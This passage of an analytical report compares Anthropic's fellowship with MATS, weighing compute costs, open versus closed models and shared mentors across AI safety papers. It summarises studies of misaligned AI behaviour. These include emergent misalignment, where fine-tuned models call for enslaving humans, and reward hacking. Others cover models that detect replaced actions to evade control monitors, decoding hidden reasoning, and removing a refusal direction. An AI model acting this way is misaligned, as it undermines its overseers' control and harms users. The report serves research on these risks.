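| Everything Nief and colleagues ran | about 12,000 | about $36,000 | 450% | 240% |

A fellow in either program could have paid for a convincing first demonstration with the first week's budget. The difference between the programs' budgets matters only for exhaustive work. Anthropic's four months of funding would cover everything Nief and colleagues ran, with $24,000 to spare, whereas a MATS fellow would need an extension. At $5 an hour, the same work would use up Anthropic's entire $60,000. But establishing that the effect exists doesn't take 10,000 experiments, and Nief and colleagues ran theirs at a university.

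The other projects have different computing needs. Finding a steering vector requires only running the model on a collection of short texts, with no training. Neuronpedia draws an attribution graph for Gemma in seconds. Training the transcoders takes the most computing, but the fellows could use a set for Gemma that the GemmaScope project had already trained and released. The largest model in the refusal paper, which was MATS work, is probably the most demanding to run because it needs several GPUs at once.

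### Cheap repetition as a source of reach

So far the argument only rules out one explanation. Its supporters also offer another, that using an open model helps a result spread. A reader who doubts the claim about cats can download Qwen in the evening and have an answer by morning. If the answer is odd, the reader can write a paper about it, which will cite the original and give someone else a reason to check.

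The 2026 follow-ups to subliminal learning look very much like this. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases. For cats it peaked at rank 8, and by rank 128 the student named cats in only 1.4% of its answers. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. A student that had learned to prefer cats under Qwen's default system prompt named them in 2.6% of its answers when the team removed that prompt. When they applied the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect came back. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method.

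With support from MATS, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism for subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, which they found with the same subtraction as before. Training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to their original values, more than half of the learned preference went away.

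If their account is right, a student shouldn't learn to like an animal from numbers when the vector for that animal can't make the original model name it. Across 16 animals in Qwen, steering success and transfer had a correlation of 0.75, and preferences for the four animals for which steering did nothing (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't transfer at all. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the parameters or used plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm.

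Morgulis and Hewitt, at Columbia University, disagreed on both points. They replaced the teacher's instruction with a trained steering vector, which makes a stronger teacher, and found transfer both when training all the parameters and when using plain gradient descent. Training a student only on numbers could also make it somewhat more likely to produce whole sentences, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They also cite a July 2026 forum post by Lawrence Feng, who found the original effect at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data.

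None of these groups could have done this work through OpenAI's service, where the effect is most reliable. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works, and customers can't swap the training algorithm, alter activations, or switch part of a model off at a single word. Open weights were necessary for the dispute to happen in this form. It helped that all three groups used Qwen2.5-7B, since each could compare its numbers with the others'. (Closed models did have minor jobs. Blank and colleagues paid for Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen the number lists for hidden references to cats, including the number 9, for a cat's nine lives.)

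Circuit tracing has spread in a similar way, though with less argument. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* applies them to how AI agents store and use information. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training a more elaborate kind of transcoder, cites the fellows' software and received German federal research funding. People outside Anthropic have also improved the original software. Neuronpedia credits Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin, along with Hanna, for the release that let the site trace circuits in Gemma 3.

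This is decent evidence that open models help turn interest into follow-up research, but much weaker evidence that they create the interest. Researchers publish many experiments on 7-billion-parameter models that need little compute, and most prompt no exchange of this kind. Subliminal learning was also startling, carried Anthropic's name, and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Any of these could have attracted the researchers who then found that repeating it took little compute. Separating the effects would require comparing equally surprising results that outsiders could and couldn't rerun. The mechanism also applies mainly to follow-up research and citations. A journalist can report the owl result without running Qwen, and a developer deciding whether to change its training would probably test its own models.

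There have been so many follow-ups partly because the effect in open models appears under some settings and not others. A result that held across settings would have been more solid, but it would have left less to argue about and so might have drawn fewer papers.

### Whether an outsider would have had the idea

Someone who credits the host can accept every figure above and still argue that Anthropic contributed the idea, which its mentors were well placed to supply, since an experiment that runs in nine minutes can take years to think of. The figures show only that outsiders were able to do the work.

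The argument is largely right for circuit tracing. Two of the Anthropic researchers who invented the method, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, mentored the fellows who wrote the library. But Anthropic had also published the method, so outsiders didn't have to reinvent it. By mid-June 2025, researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI had posted their own graphs for two other small models on Neuronpedia. Someone else would probably have released a usable library before long, though perhaps later and less polished. Only Anthropic supplied the original method, which it had developed in its own research, outside the fellowship.

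The reply is weaker for persona vectors, because the central technique was already public and a MATS team had demonstrated it. An outsider would still have had to think of using the vectors to screen training data. That is a real contribution but a smaller step, and many people were working with steering vectors by 2025.

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for the open-model view to explain. Small open models and cheap fine-tuning had been available for about two years before anyone published the experiment. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, the clearest precursor is a 2019 study of image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a student model on subtly altered pictures with labels that looked wrong, and it still learned to classify ordinary pictures well. The equivalent for language models wasn't published until six years later, a gap that cost can't explain.

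An outsider who did have the idea might also have missed the effect. Morgulis and Hewitt tried the original recipe on four open models and got meaningful transfer in only one, and Nief and colleagues saw almost nothing in Llama 3.1. Someone who began with Llama could easily have concluded that the idea was wrong and moved on. The effect would have been clearer in OpenAI's models, but only someone curious enough to pay for a second attempt would have seen it.

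The idea was rare, but it could still have come from outside a laboratory. Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as a follow-up to emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in general. Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans co-wrote both papers, and Evans runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit that doesn't train frontier models. So the research that led to the number lists began outside Anthropic, among people who could have mentored the project in an independent program. It is much harder to say whether they would have tried it that year without Anthropic's fellows to run the experiments.

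## Whether larger or closed models changed the findings

Three papers are a small sample, and someone who wanted to credit the laboratory could pick three others. A fairer test needs more papers and a rule for choosing them.

This section considers the work that each program chose to display. Anthropic's program page highlights nine projects. MATS's research page opens with six papers out of date order and then lists the rest from newest to oldest, so MATS probably chose those six to go first. Selecting papers by citations would track reach more closely, but neither page gives citation counts.

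The last column of the table lists the highest level of access each project seems to have needed, judging by how its authors or their program describe it. A project counts as "public API" if some of its main results came from closed models that anyone could pay to use.

| Project | Program displaying it | Models | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B | public API, with fine-tuning |
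| Open-source circuit tracing | Anthropic | Gemma 2 (2B), Llama 3.2 (1B) | open weights |
| Agentic misalignment | Anthropic | 16 frontier models | public API |
| Rapid response to jailbreaks | Anthropic (probably begun at MATS) | GPT-4o, two small open models | public API |
| Exploits in blockchain contracts | Anthropic | not named | unclear |
| Petri | Anthropic | not named | unclear |
| TASTE | Anthropic | not named | unclear |
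| SLEIGHT-bench | Anthropic | not named | unclear |
| Model spec midtraining | Anthropic | not named | unclear |
| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | MATS | not named, but the method reads activations | open weights |
| Sycophancy (2023) | MATS | five AI assistants, plus preference models | public API, possibly internal |
| Activation engineering (2023) | MATS | LLaMA-3, OPT | open weights |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | MATS | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | public API, with fine-tuning |
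| Biases in the Blind Spot (2026) | MATS | six language models | public API |
| Stealing Reasoning Traces (2026) | MATS | closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | public API |

No project clearly needed internal access. Three needed only open weights, six needed a public API, one may have needed internal access, and five are unclear. The five unclear projects are all Anthropic's, so anywhere from zero to five of its nine projects may have used private systems.

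The one possible case of internal access came through MATS. The sycophancy team optimised answers against preference models, which score how much people would like an answer. Developers tend to keep such models private, and MATS doesn't identify the owner in its summary. The paper's last author is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, so it is plausible that the team used a private model.

A different selection rule would change these counts. Restricting the table to work from 2025 onwards would remove the three MATS papers from 2023 and the rapid-response paper from 2024, and with them the only hint of internal access. Ranking by citations would favour MATS, which has more than 215 publications and has had longer to collect citations. It would probably bring in the 2024 refusal paper, which used only open models. Including every paper with a likely Anthropic fellow on it would add the unsupervised elicitation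 paper, and so at least one clear case of internal access. Ranking by developer use might add more such cases, since developers have the most reason to adopt work already tested on their own systems.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Six of the projects relied on closed models that anyone could pay to use, but the table can't show whether those models were necessary or just convenient. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because researchers have since looked for it in open models with half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

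*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The team also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones.

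The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained three sets of control models. They trained one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same way, so they suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

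However, the 20% figure depends on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues' *Nature* paper lists a nonprofit, several universities and the UK's AI Security Institute among its affiliations, but no frontier laboratory. MATS displays the first version of the work, and its entry for the *Nature* paper names Daniel Tan as the MATS fellow. He is one of nine authors, so MATS can claim a part in the result but probably not most of the credit. Even so, the paper is a clear example of research involving a fellow from an independent program reaching *Nature* with no frontier laboratory affiliation listed.

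The team also used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for experiments that OpenAI's service doesn't allow. They tested it after every 10 steps of training to see when the misalignment appeared. They also trained the base version, which answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task. It became misaligned too, so the effect can't come entirely from the way companies turn base models into assistants. The striking results came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but much of the work on causes needed open weights.

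### Repeating the experiment on open models

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

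Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. Any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, so the researchers measured the effect as a difference:

*Δ = average score after secure-code training − average score after insecure-code training*

A positive Δ means the insecure code did extra damage. Each open model was trained twice with different random seeds, and the effect was called consistent only if it was statistically significant both times.

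| Open model | Parameters | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | one seed only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | one seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | one seed only |
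| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | – | – | none |

Δ was 2.38 for GPT-4o, whose size Schreiber and Goldstein took from an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, size correlated with the strength of the effect at 0.67, though most of that correlation comes from the few models above 200 billion parameters.

Model size changed this finding. A fellow who had tried insecure code only on a model with 8 billion parameters would probably have seen nothing and dropped the idea. But a closed model wasn't necessary, because the largest effect in the study was in DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download.

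Running a model with 671 billion parameters takes at least 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, because the parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes at two bytes each. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $51 an hour, so the $8,000 a month that MATS provides for compute would buy about 157 hours. This is enough for a few careful experiments, but hardly for the thousands of runs that people have done on 7-billion-parameter models. Paying OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o is much easier.

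Size also doesn't fully explain the effect. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has as many parameters as the finished assistant but showed a weaker and less reliable effect. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein started to see it consistently. This might be because the Qwen model specialises in code, but the two teams also used different questions and scoring.

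Open weights also let researchers test whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own Qwen runs that early stopping was unlikely to work. Researchers outside OpenAI can't run the same test on GPT-4o, because the fine-tuning service doesn't provide the intermediate copies. Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

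### Smaller models with different training data

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by changing the training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Betley and colleagues summarise, they replaced insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, twice the rate insecure code had produced in GPT-4o. Larger models still gave more misaligned answers, except in the Gemma family.

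This seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who found no misalignment in most models of that size. But they also trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. They cite similar results from another group, which found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B but a rate of about 42% from medical data. In the 8-billion-parameter version, medical data produced a rate of only 0 to 9%.

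So small models were enough to show emergent misalignment once someone had found the right data. But bad medical advice is closer to the test questions than insecure code is, so a model trained to endanger patients may not have to generalise as far to endanger other people. The original result was surprising because the behaviour spread so far from the training data, and the small models reproduce less of that spread. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested the medically trained models for general untruthfulness, which is further from the training data, only 7 of the 12 had become less truthful.

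Subliminal learning is a similar case. Morgulis and Hewitt used a stronger recipe, which worked better than the original in all four of their small models. A null result in a small model can therefore mean that the recipe was too weak rather than that the model was too small.

The smaller models also made it easier to look for a mechanism. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. They found that models misaligned in different ways had similar internal representations of misalignment. They also extracted a direction for misalignment, and removing it from the activations can reduce the bad behaviour. Turner and Soligo did this work as MATS fellows. Like other work on activations, it needed an open model.

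### Results that need a frontier model

Some questions are about the most capable models, so testing a small one can't answer them. One is whether a model can tell when somebody has replaced one of its actions. This matters in AI control, the practice of limiting the harm an untrusted model can do by monitoring its actions and replacing the unsafe ones. A model that notices a replacement may learn how the monitor works and get around it. Schaeffer, Panfilov and colleagues tested 13 models for this in *CIAware-Bench* (2026), a paper on MATS's list.

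The researchers measured detection by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.90 on essays and 0.91 on a set of coding problems. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.77 on the essays. The researchers found that scores rose sharply with these newest models, so a study of older or weaker ones would have been falsely reassuring. But an outsider can still study this question by sending text to commercial models.

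The subliminal-learning team also needed a larger model for one claim. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, tests whether a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through numbers. The team made the teacher by training GPT-4.1, rather than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, on the insecure-code data. The student could still become misaligned after they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Emergent misalignment is weak in less capable models, so a small teacher might have had little to pass on. OpenAI's public service was again enough to run the experiment.

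The finding in the MATS paper on stealing reasoning traces depended on closed models, because open models have no hidden reasoning to steal. Several companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning by encrypting it before sending it to customers. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found that they could feed the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company, which would decode it. This did not depend on a laboratory's permission.

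### Reward hacking in production training

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), a staff paper rather than a fellowship result, differs because it is about a company's own training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, such as making a test pass without fixing the program. The team studied models that learned to do this in reinforcement-learning environments from Anthropic's real training, and found that the models also became misaligned in broader ways.

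Outsiders have studied parts of the same question. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating and also found broader misalignment. But according to Schreiber and Goldstein, the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues also gave their models examples of cheating to copy, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to discover it.

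Two papers on MATS's list come closer to Anthropic's set-up. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues let models of up to 8 billion parameters learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and tested a way to confine the cheating to parameters they could later delete. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written principles, then found that it easily learned to break them when rewarded for doing so.

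None of these studies repeats Anthropic's experiment. They can show that rewarding a model for cheating has bad effects under conditions the researchers built. But only someone with access to Anthropic's environments for training Claude can find out whether ordinary commercial training produces the problem by accident. A developer would care about the result largely because of that question, and a small open model doesn't help answer it.

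Being an Anthropic fellow doesn't necessarily help either. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes a fellows' project from May 2025, supervised by Jack Lindsey. The fellows were looking inside open models for features behind emergent misalignment, and stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done similar work. As Betley and colleagues describe it, the OpenAI team identified a "toxic persona" feature. The team also studied a version of o3-mini without the usual safety training, a kind of model that companies seldom let outsiders use. At least in this case, OpenAI's staff had private access, while the Anthropic fellows used open models that were available to everyone.

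### What a four-month lag is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, a researcher who needs to study the inside of a model can usually wait a few months for an equally capable open one, which requires no one's permission. Private access would then mostly provide a head start. This could still affect reach because Anthropic's fellowship also lasts four months, so an outsider who waits for the open model might begin just as the fellow publishes.

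For experiments that only require sending text to a model, the lag hardly matters, because outsiders can pay to use a closed model as soon as it is released. A laboratory has an advantage in these experiments only before then.

The estimate also applies to the best open models, which tend to be very large. A 7-billion-parameter model that fits on one GPU is much further behind. Two models with similar capabilities can also behave differently in an experiment, as Qwen and Llama did with subliminal learning, so repeating the experiment on an open model that arrives four months later may not answer the original question.

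*AuditBench* (2026), another paper on MATS's list, suggests that access to a model's private parameters won't always produce the best findings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent try to uncover them. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent text to the model. The researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so the result may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own.

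Open models can't make up for a lack of access to training runs, however quickly they catch up with closed models. A download usually leaves out the training data, the tasks and grading rules used in reinforcement learning, and the copies of the model saved during training. Someone can therefore study a strange behaviour in the finished model in detail and still be unable to tell which part of the training caused it.

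Similarly, a downloaded model comes with no record of what millions of people ask a commercial assistant or how it answers them. Outsiders sometimes obtain fragments of this data. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning that developers had posted publicly, probably without realising what was in them, and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords or other credentials. But people who post their session logs are unlikely to be typical users, and a researcher measuring how often an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in practice would need the company's records.

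## Mentors, co-authors and fellows shared by both kinds of program

Comparing Anthropic's fellows with MATS fellows doesn't isolate the effect of the host, because Anthropic is also involved in MATS projects. Its researchers supervise MATS fellows, and some well-known papers credit both programs or come from people who went through both.

### Laboratory mentors inside MATS

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each built around a research agenda. In the stream it calls the "megastream", a group of mentors shares a single application and often supervises projects jointly. Its fellows do research on language models, including AI control, model welfare and security.

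Their program starts with a pitch session that Anthropic runs. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit known for its work on AI control) and other organisations describe projects for fellows to take on. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. They get their projects in the second week, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones.

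Anthropic's own program is similar: mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose. So a megastream fellow can get the idea and the supervisor from Anthropic, while MATS runs admissions and pays the stipend. MATS also describes an "Anthropic Stream" in nearly the same words, and adds that its fellows often go on to long-term jobs at places like Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. It is unclear what share of each MATS cohort works under these mentors.

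Google DeepMind's influence on MATS comes largely through Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at the company. He has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, at least four times as many people as Anthropic planned to admit to its pilot. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025), one of the resulting papers, examines which steps in a model's reasoning matter most and credits Nanda as main supervisor.

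Because many MATS fellows also have laboratory mentors, a small gap between the programs is hard to interpret. If those mentors extend a paper's reach, they do so at MATS too, and comparing the programs will understate what laboratories contribute. Even if MATS papers had as much reach as Anthropic's, laboratories could still make a difference.

One way around this is to compare streams within MATS, which would keep the host the same. Some streams have no laboratory mentors, such as the one run by the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. But that stream also differs from the megastream in subject. It is for people with a strong mathematical background, while the megastream does experiments on language models. The two kinds of work are probably cited at different rates, whoever supervises them.

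### Collaborations before Anthropic had a fellowship

Anthropic's researchers were already supervising outsiders before the company hosted anyone. In its December 2024 announcement, Anthropic put an asterisk beside 12 pieces of work from its mentors' collaborations with outside researchers. The work covers jailbreaks, reward hacking, introspection in language models and several other subjects.

At least one of the 12 was partly a MATS project. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that a weaker judge answers questions more accurately when two stronger models argue for opposite answers. Two of the three joint lead authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, list MATS as an affiliation. The third, Akbir Khan, was at University College London. Four of the ten authors list Anthropic, including the last author, Ethan Perez.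 Anthropic and MATS could therefore both fairly claim the paper, Anthropic as a forerunner of its own program and MATS as a result of its independent one.

A second item on the list, on deploying untrusted models safely, has Jiaxin Wen as its first author. Perez mentored Wen as a MATS fellow in the summer before it came out, so it was probably a MATS project too. Whether MATS fellows worked on the other ten is unconfirmed.

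The list suggests a better test than comparing programs. Perez and his colleagues supervised outsiders before and after Anthropic began to host them in March 2025. If hosting matters, the later projects should have wider reach than the earlier ones under the same mentors. Because the field also grew a great deal in those years, a fair test would have to compare each paper with others from its own year.

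### Papers that credit both programs

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on persona vectors and found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Its first author, Christina Lu, lists MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Oxford as affiliations. Another author, Jonathan Michala, lists only MATS. The other three are Anthropic staff, including the last author, Jack Lindsey.

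Although three of the paper's co-authors were laboratory staff, Lu and colleagues measured activations in open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and not in Claude. To help prepare the experiments, they used Claude to draw up a list of 275 characters and write the prompts that told the models to play them. Having co-authors from a laboratory evidently doesn't always mean that a study examines that laboratory's private models.

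The blockchain project that found $4.6 million worth of exploits also belongs to both programs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues list both first authors under "MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program", and MATS includes the project in its research, with Winnie Xiao as the fellow. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed the exploits. All three are commercial products, so public API access would probably have been enough. Some press coverage treated this joint project as Anthropic's alone.

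*Activation Oracles* credits only MATS, although it looks like another joint paper. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, such as what that model's secret word was. Adam Karvonen did the work as a MATS fellow, jointly supervised by Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic.

Three further co-authors from Anthropic ran all the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which required activations that no outsider can get. This shows that lab staff at least sometimes run the part of an independently hosted fellow's project that needs internal access, a point that the rapid-response work and the elicitation paper left open.

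The private half was also less important, because the central finding doesn't depend on the Claude results. All four of the paper's main tests used open-weight models, and training the oracle for the smallest of them took 10 hours on one GPU. Claude appeared only in the additional experiments. In one of these, researchers fine-tuned a model on facts about fictional people and tested whether the oracle could recover those facts. It was right 35% of the time for Claude and about 14% of the time for the open models. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they trained the Claude version differently, which may explain some of the gap.

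### Separating the host from the senior author

Laboratory staff supervise in both kinds of program, so the host and the senior author need separate labels. The senior author is usually listed last and, in this field, is normally the main supervisor. The table gives one example of each combination.

| Host | Senior author on a laboratory's staff | Senior author outside the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
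| Anthropic | **A.** Persona vectors, 2025 (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic) | **B.** Subliminal learning, 2025 (Owain Evans, Truthful AI) |
| MATS | **C.** Debate, 2024 (Ethan Perez, Anthropic and FAR AI) | **D.** Sparse autoencoders, 2023 (Lee Sharkey, Apollo Research) |

Cell D contains *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which splits a model's activations into parts that people can more easily interpret. One of its three joint lead authors lists MATS as an affiliation, and no author lists a frontier laboratory.

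With enough papers in each cell, and *A* to *D* standing for the average reach in each, three comparisons would be informative:

- *A − C* and *B − D* compare hosts while keeping the kind of senior author the same, so they estimate what the host adds.
- *A − B* and *C − D* compare senior authors under the same host, so they estimate what a staff supervisor adds.
- *(A − B) − (C − D)* estimates whether a staff supervisor adds more when the laboratory is also the host, for example because the company shares its systems more freely with its own fellows.

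One paper per cell is too few to estimate any of these. The four papers are on different subjects, and the oldest has had about two more years than the newest to be cited. Cell B will probably stay nearly empty, because Anthropic matches its fellows with its own mentors and an outside senior author is an exception. Most evidence about hosting will therefore come from comparing cells A and C, since an Anthropic researcher supervises in both.

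Sorting papers into cells takes judgment. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists Nanda as last author, with no affiliation. The paper belongs in C if classified by his employer, but in D if classified by its title page. It has more than 400 citations, so it could shift the average of whichever cell it is put in, and with a small sample that might be enough to reverse the conclusion. *The Assistant Axis* has two hosts and doesn't fit in any cell.

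An "outside" paper can also have laboratory staff among its authors. Marks, who co-supervised *Activation Oracles*, co-wrote the subliminal-learning paper. Testing whether staff co-authors matter, as opposed to staff supervisors, would require sorting the papers again by whether any author worked at a laboratory.

Two papers with the same senior author are a closer match than anything in the table. Evans is last author on both subliminal learning, which Anthropic hosted, and emergent misalignment, which had a MATS fellow among its authors. Both appeared in *Nature* in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that a result needs a laboratory host to reach a journal like that. The evidence is modest because the MATS fellow was one of nine authors and people only think to compare these papers now that both are famous. A pair picked before publication would be much more convincing.

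### Fellows who move between programs

Andy Arditi went through three programs. He and Oscar Obeso began the refusal project under Nina Panickssery in SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for AI safety research. Arditi continued it at MATS under Nanda, and later joined Anthropic's program and co-wrote the persona-vectors paper. Panickssery worked on steering vectors at MATS in 2023 and listed Anthropic as her employer by the time the refusal paper appeared in June 2024.

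Others followed similar routes. Alwin Peng started his rapid-response work at MATS, was at Anthropic when he published it, and is a co-author of the blockchain paper. Xiao, one of the two fellows on that paper, also co-wrote *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's security-research site, though it is unclear whether Anthropic had hired her by then. Support staff overlap too. Arditi and colleagues thanked Henry Sleight as part of the MATS team, and Lu and colleagues thanked him for his support on their jointly credited paper.

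Where the order is known, fellows did MATS first. This is partly because MATS ran its first full cohort almost three years before Anthropic's fellows started. There may also be a regular route from MATS to Anthropic's program. According to MATS, megastream fellows frequently receive funding and mentorship after the program to complete their projects. If some of that funding comes through Anthropic's program, a fellow could change hosts mid-paper, keep the same mentor and experiment, and properly list both hosts. The double affiliations are consistent with this explanation, but also with fellows doing the two programs one after the other.

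These examples all come from successful papers, so they can't show how common such moves are. But they do complicate counting results by program. If Arditi learned to do this kind of research at MATS and used those skills at Anthropic, MATS deserves some of the credit for persona vectors, but a count by host would give all of it to Anthropic.

### Strong applicants as a rival explanation

Perhaps neither program does much to increase reach, and both admit people who would have written widely read papers anyway. The selection criteria make this plausible. Anthropic asked its first applicants for evidence such as competition awards, significant open-source contributions or previous research, though it also welcomed people new to AI safety. Both programs test applicants before admitting them. Some of the same researchers mentor in both programs, and they presumably value the same qualities in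 fellows from either one.

Before Anthropic's program existed, Arditi had already written the paper that Nanda calls his most cited from MATS. The persona vectors paper later did well, possibly because of the laboratory's hosting and possibly because Arditi was on the team.

But if both programs admit similar people, selection can explain why both produce well-known work, though not why one program's results would reach further than the other's. A comparison between hosts is then cleaner, because the fellows are alike. Selection can explain a gap between the programs only if the stronger candidates end up mostly in one of them. Anyone who attributes Anthropic's reach entirely to selection has to assume this uneven split, but the evidence of shared mentors, similar tests and fellows who qualify for both programs fits better with the two admitting similar people.

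That evidence is about who gets in, and we can infer little from it about which program people choose when both accept them. Neither program's results include a comparison group of similar people who went elsewhere.

Timing could also make selection uneven. If Anthropic tends to get people after MATS has trained them, its fellows will be more experienced on average, even if they were no more talented to begin with, and their papers should do better under any host. A comparison could partly correct for this by matching fellows on what they had published before their fellowships.

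### What the mentor brings and what the host brings

The refusal paper's unusually detailed acknowledgements list who contributed what. Panickssery first proposed looking for a direction that controls refusal, and Arditi found that removing it makes a model stop refusing. Nanda was the main supervisor. Two other organisations, the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, funded the work, and Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, provided much of the computing. The MATS team gave general support, and the researchers used two shared workspaces.

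If Anthropic had hosted the same project, the stipend, the computing and the announcement would have been different. The idea and the person who carried it out could have been the same, but Nanda could not have supervised it as an Anthropic mentor without changing jobs.

At MATS, the host's contribution to a paper can be quite narrow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents already on the market, thanks MATS for a research manager, who helps fellows plan their work and keep it moving, and for stipends for two of its authors. Apart from making the paper possible to finish, this support would not obviously affect how many people read it.

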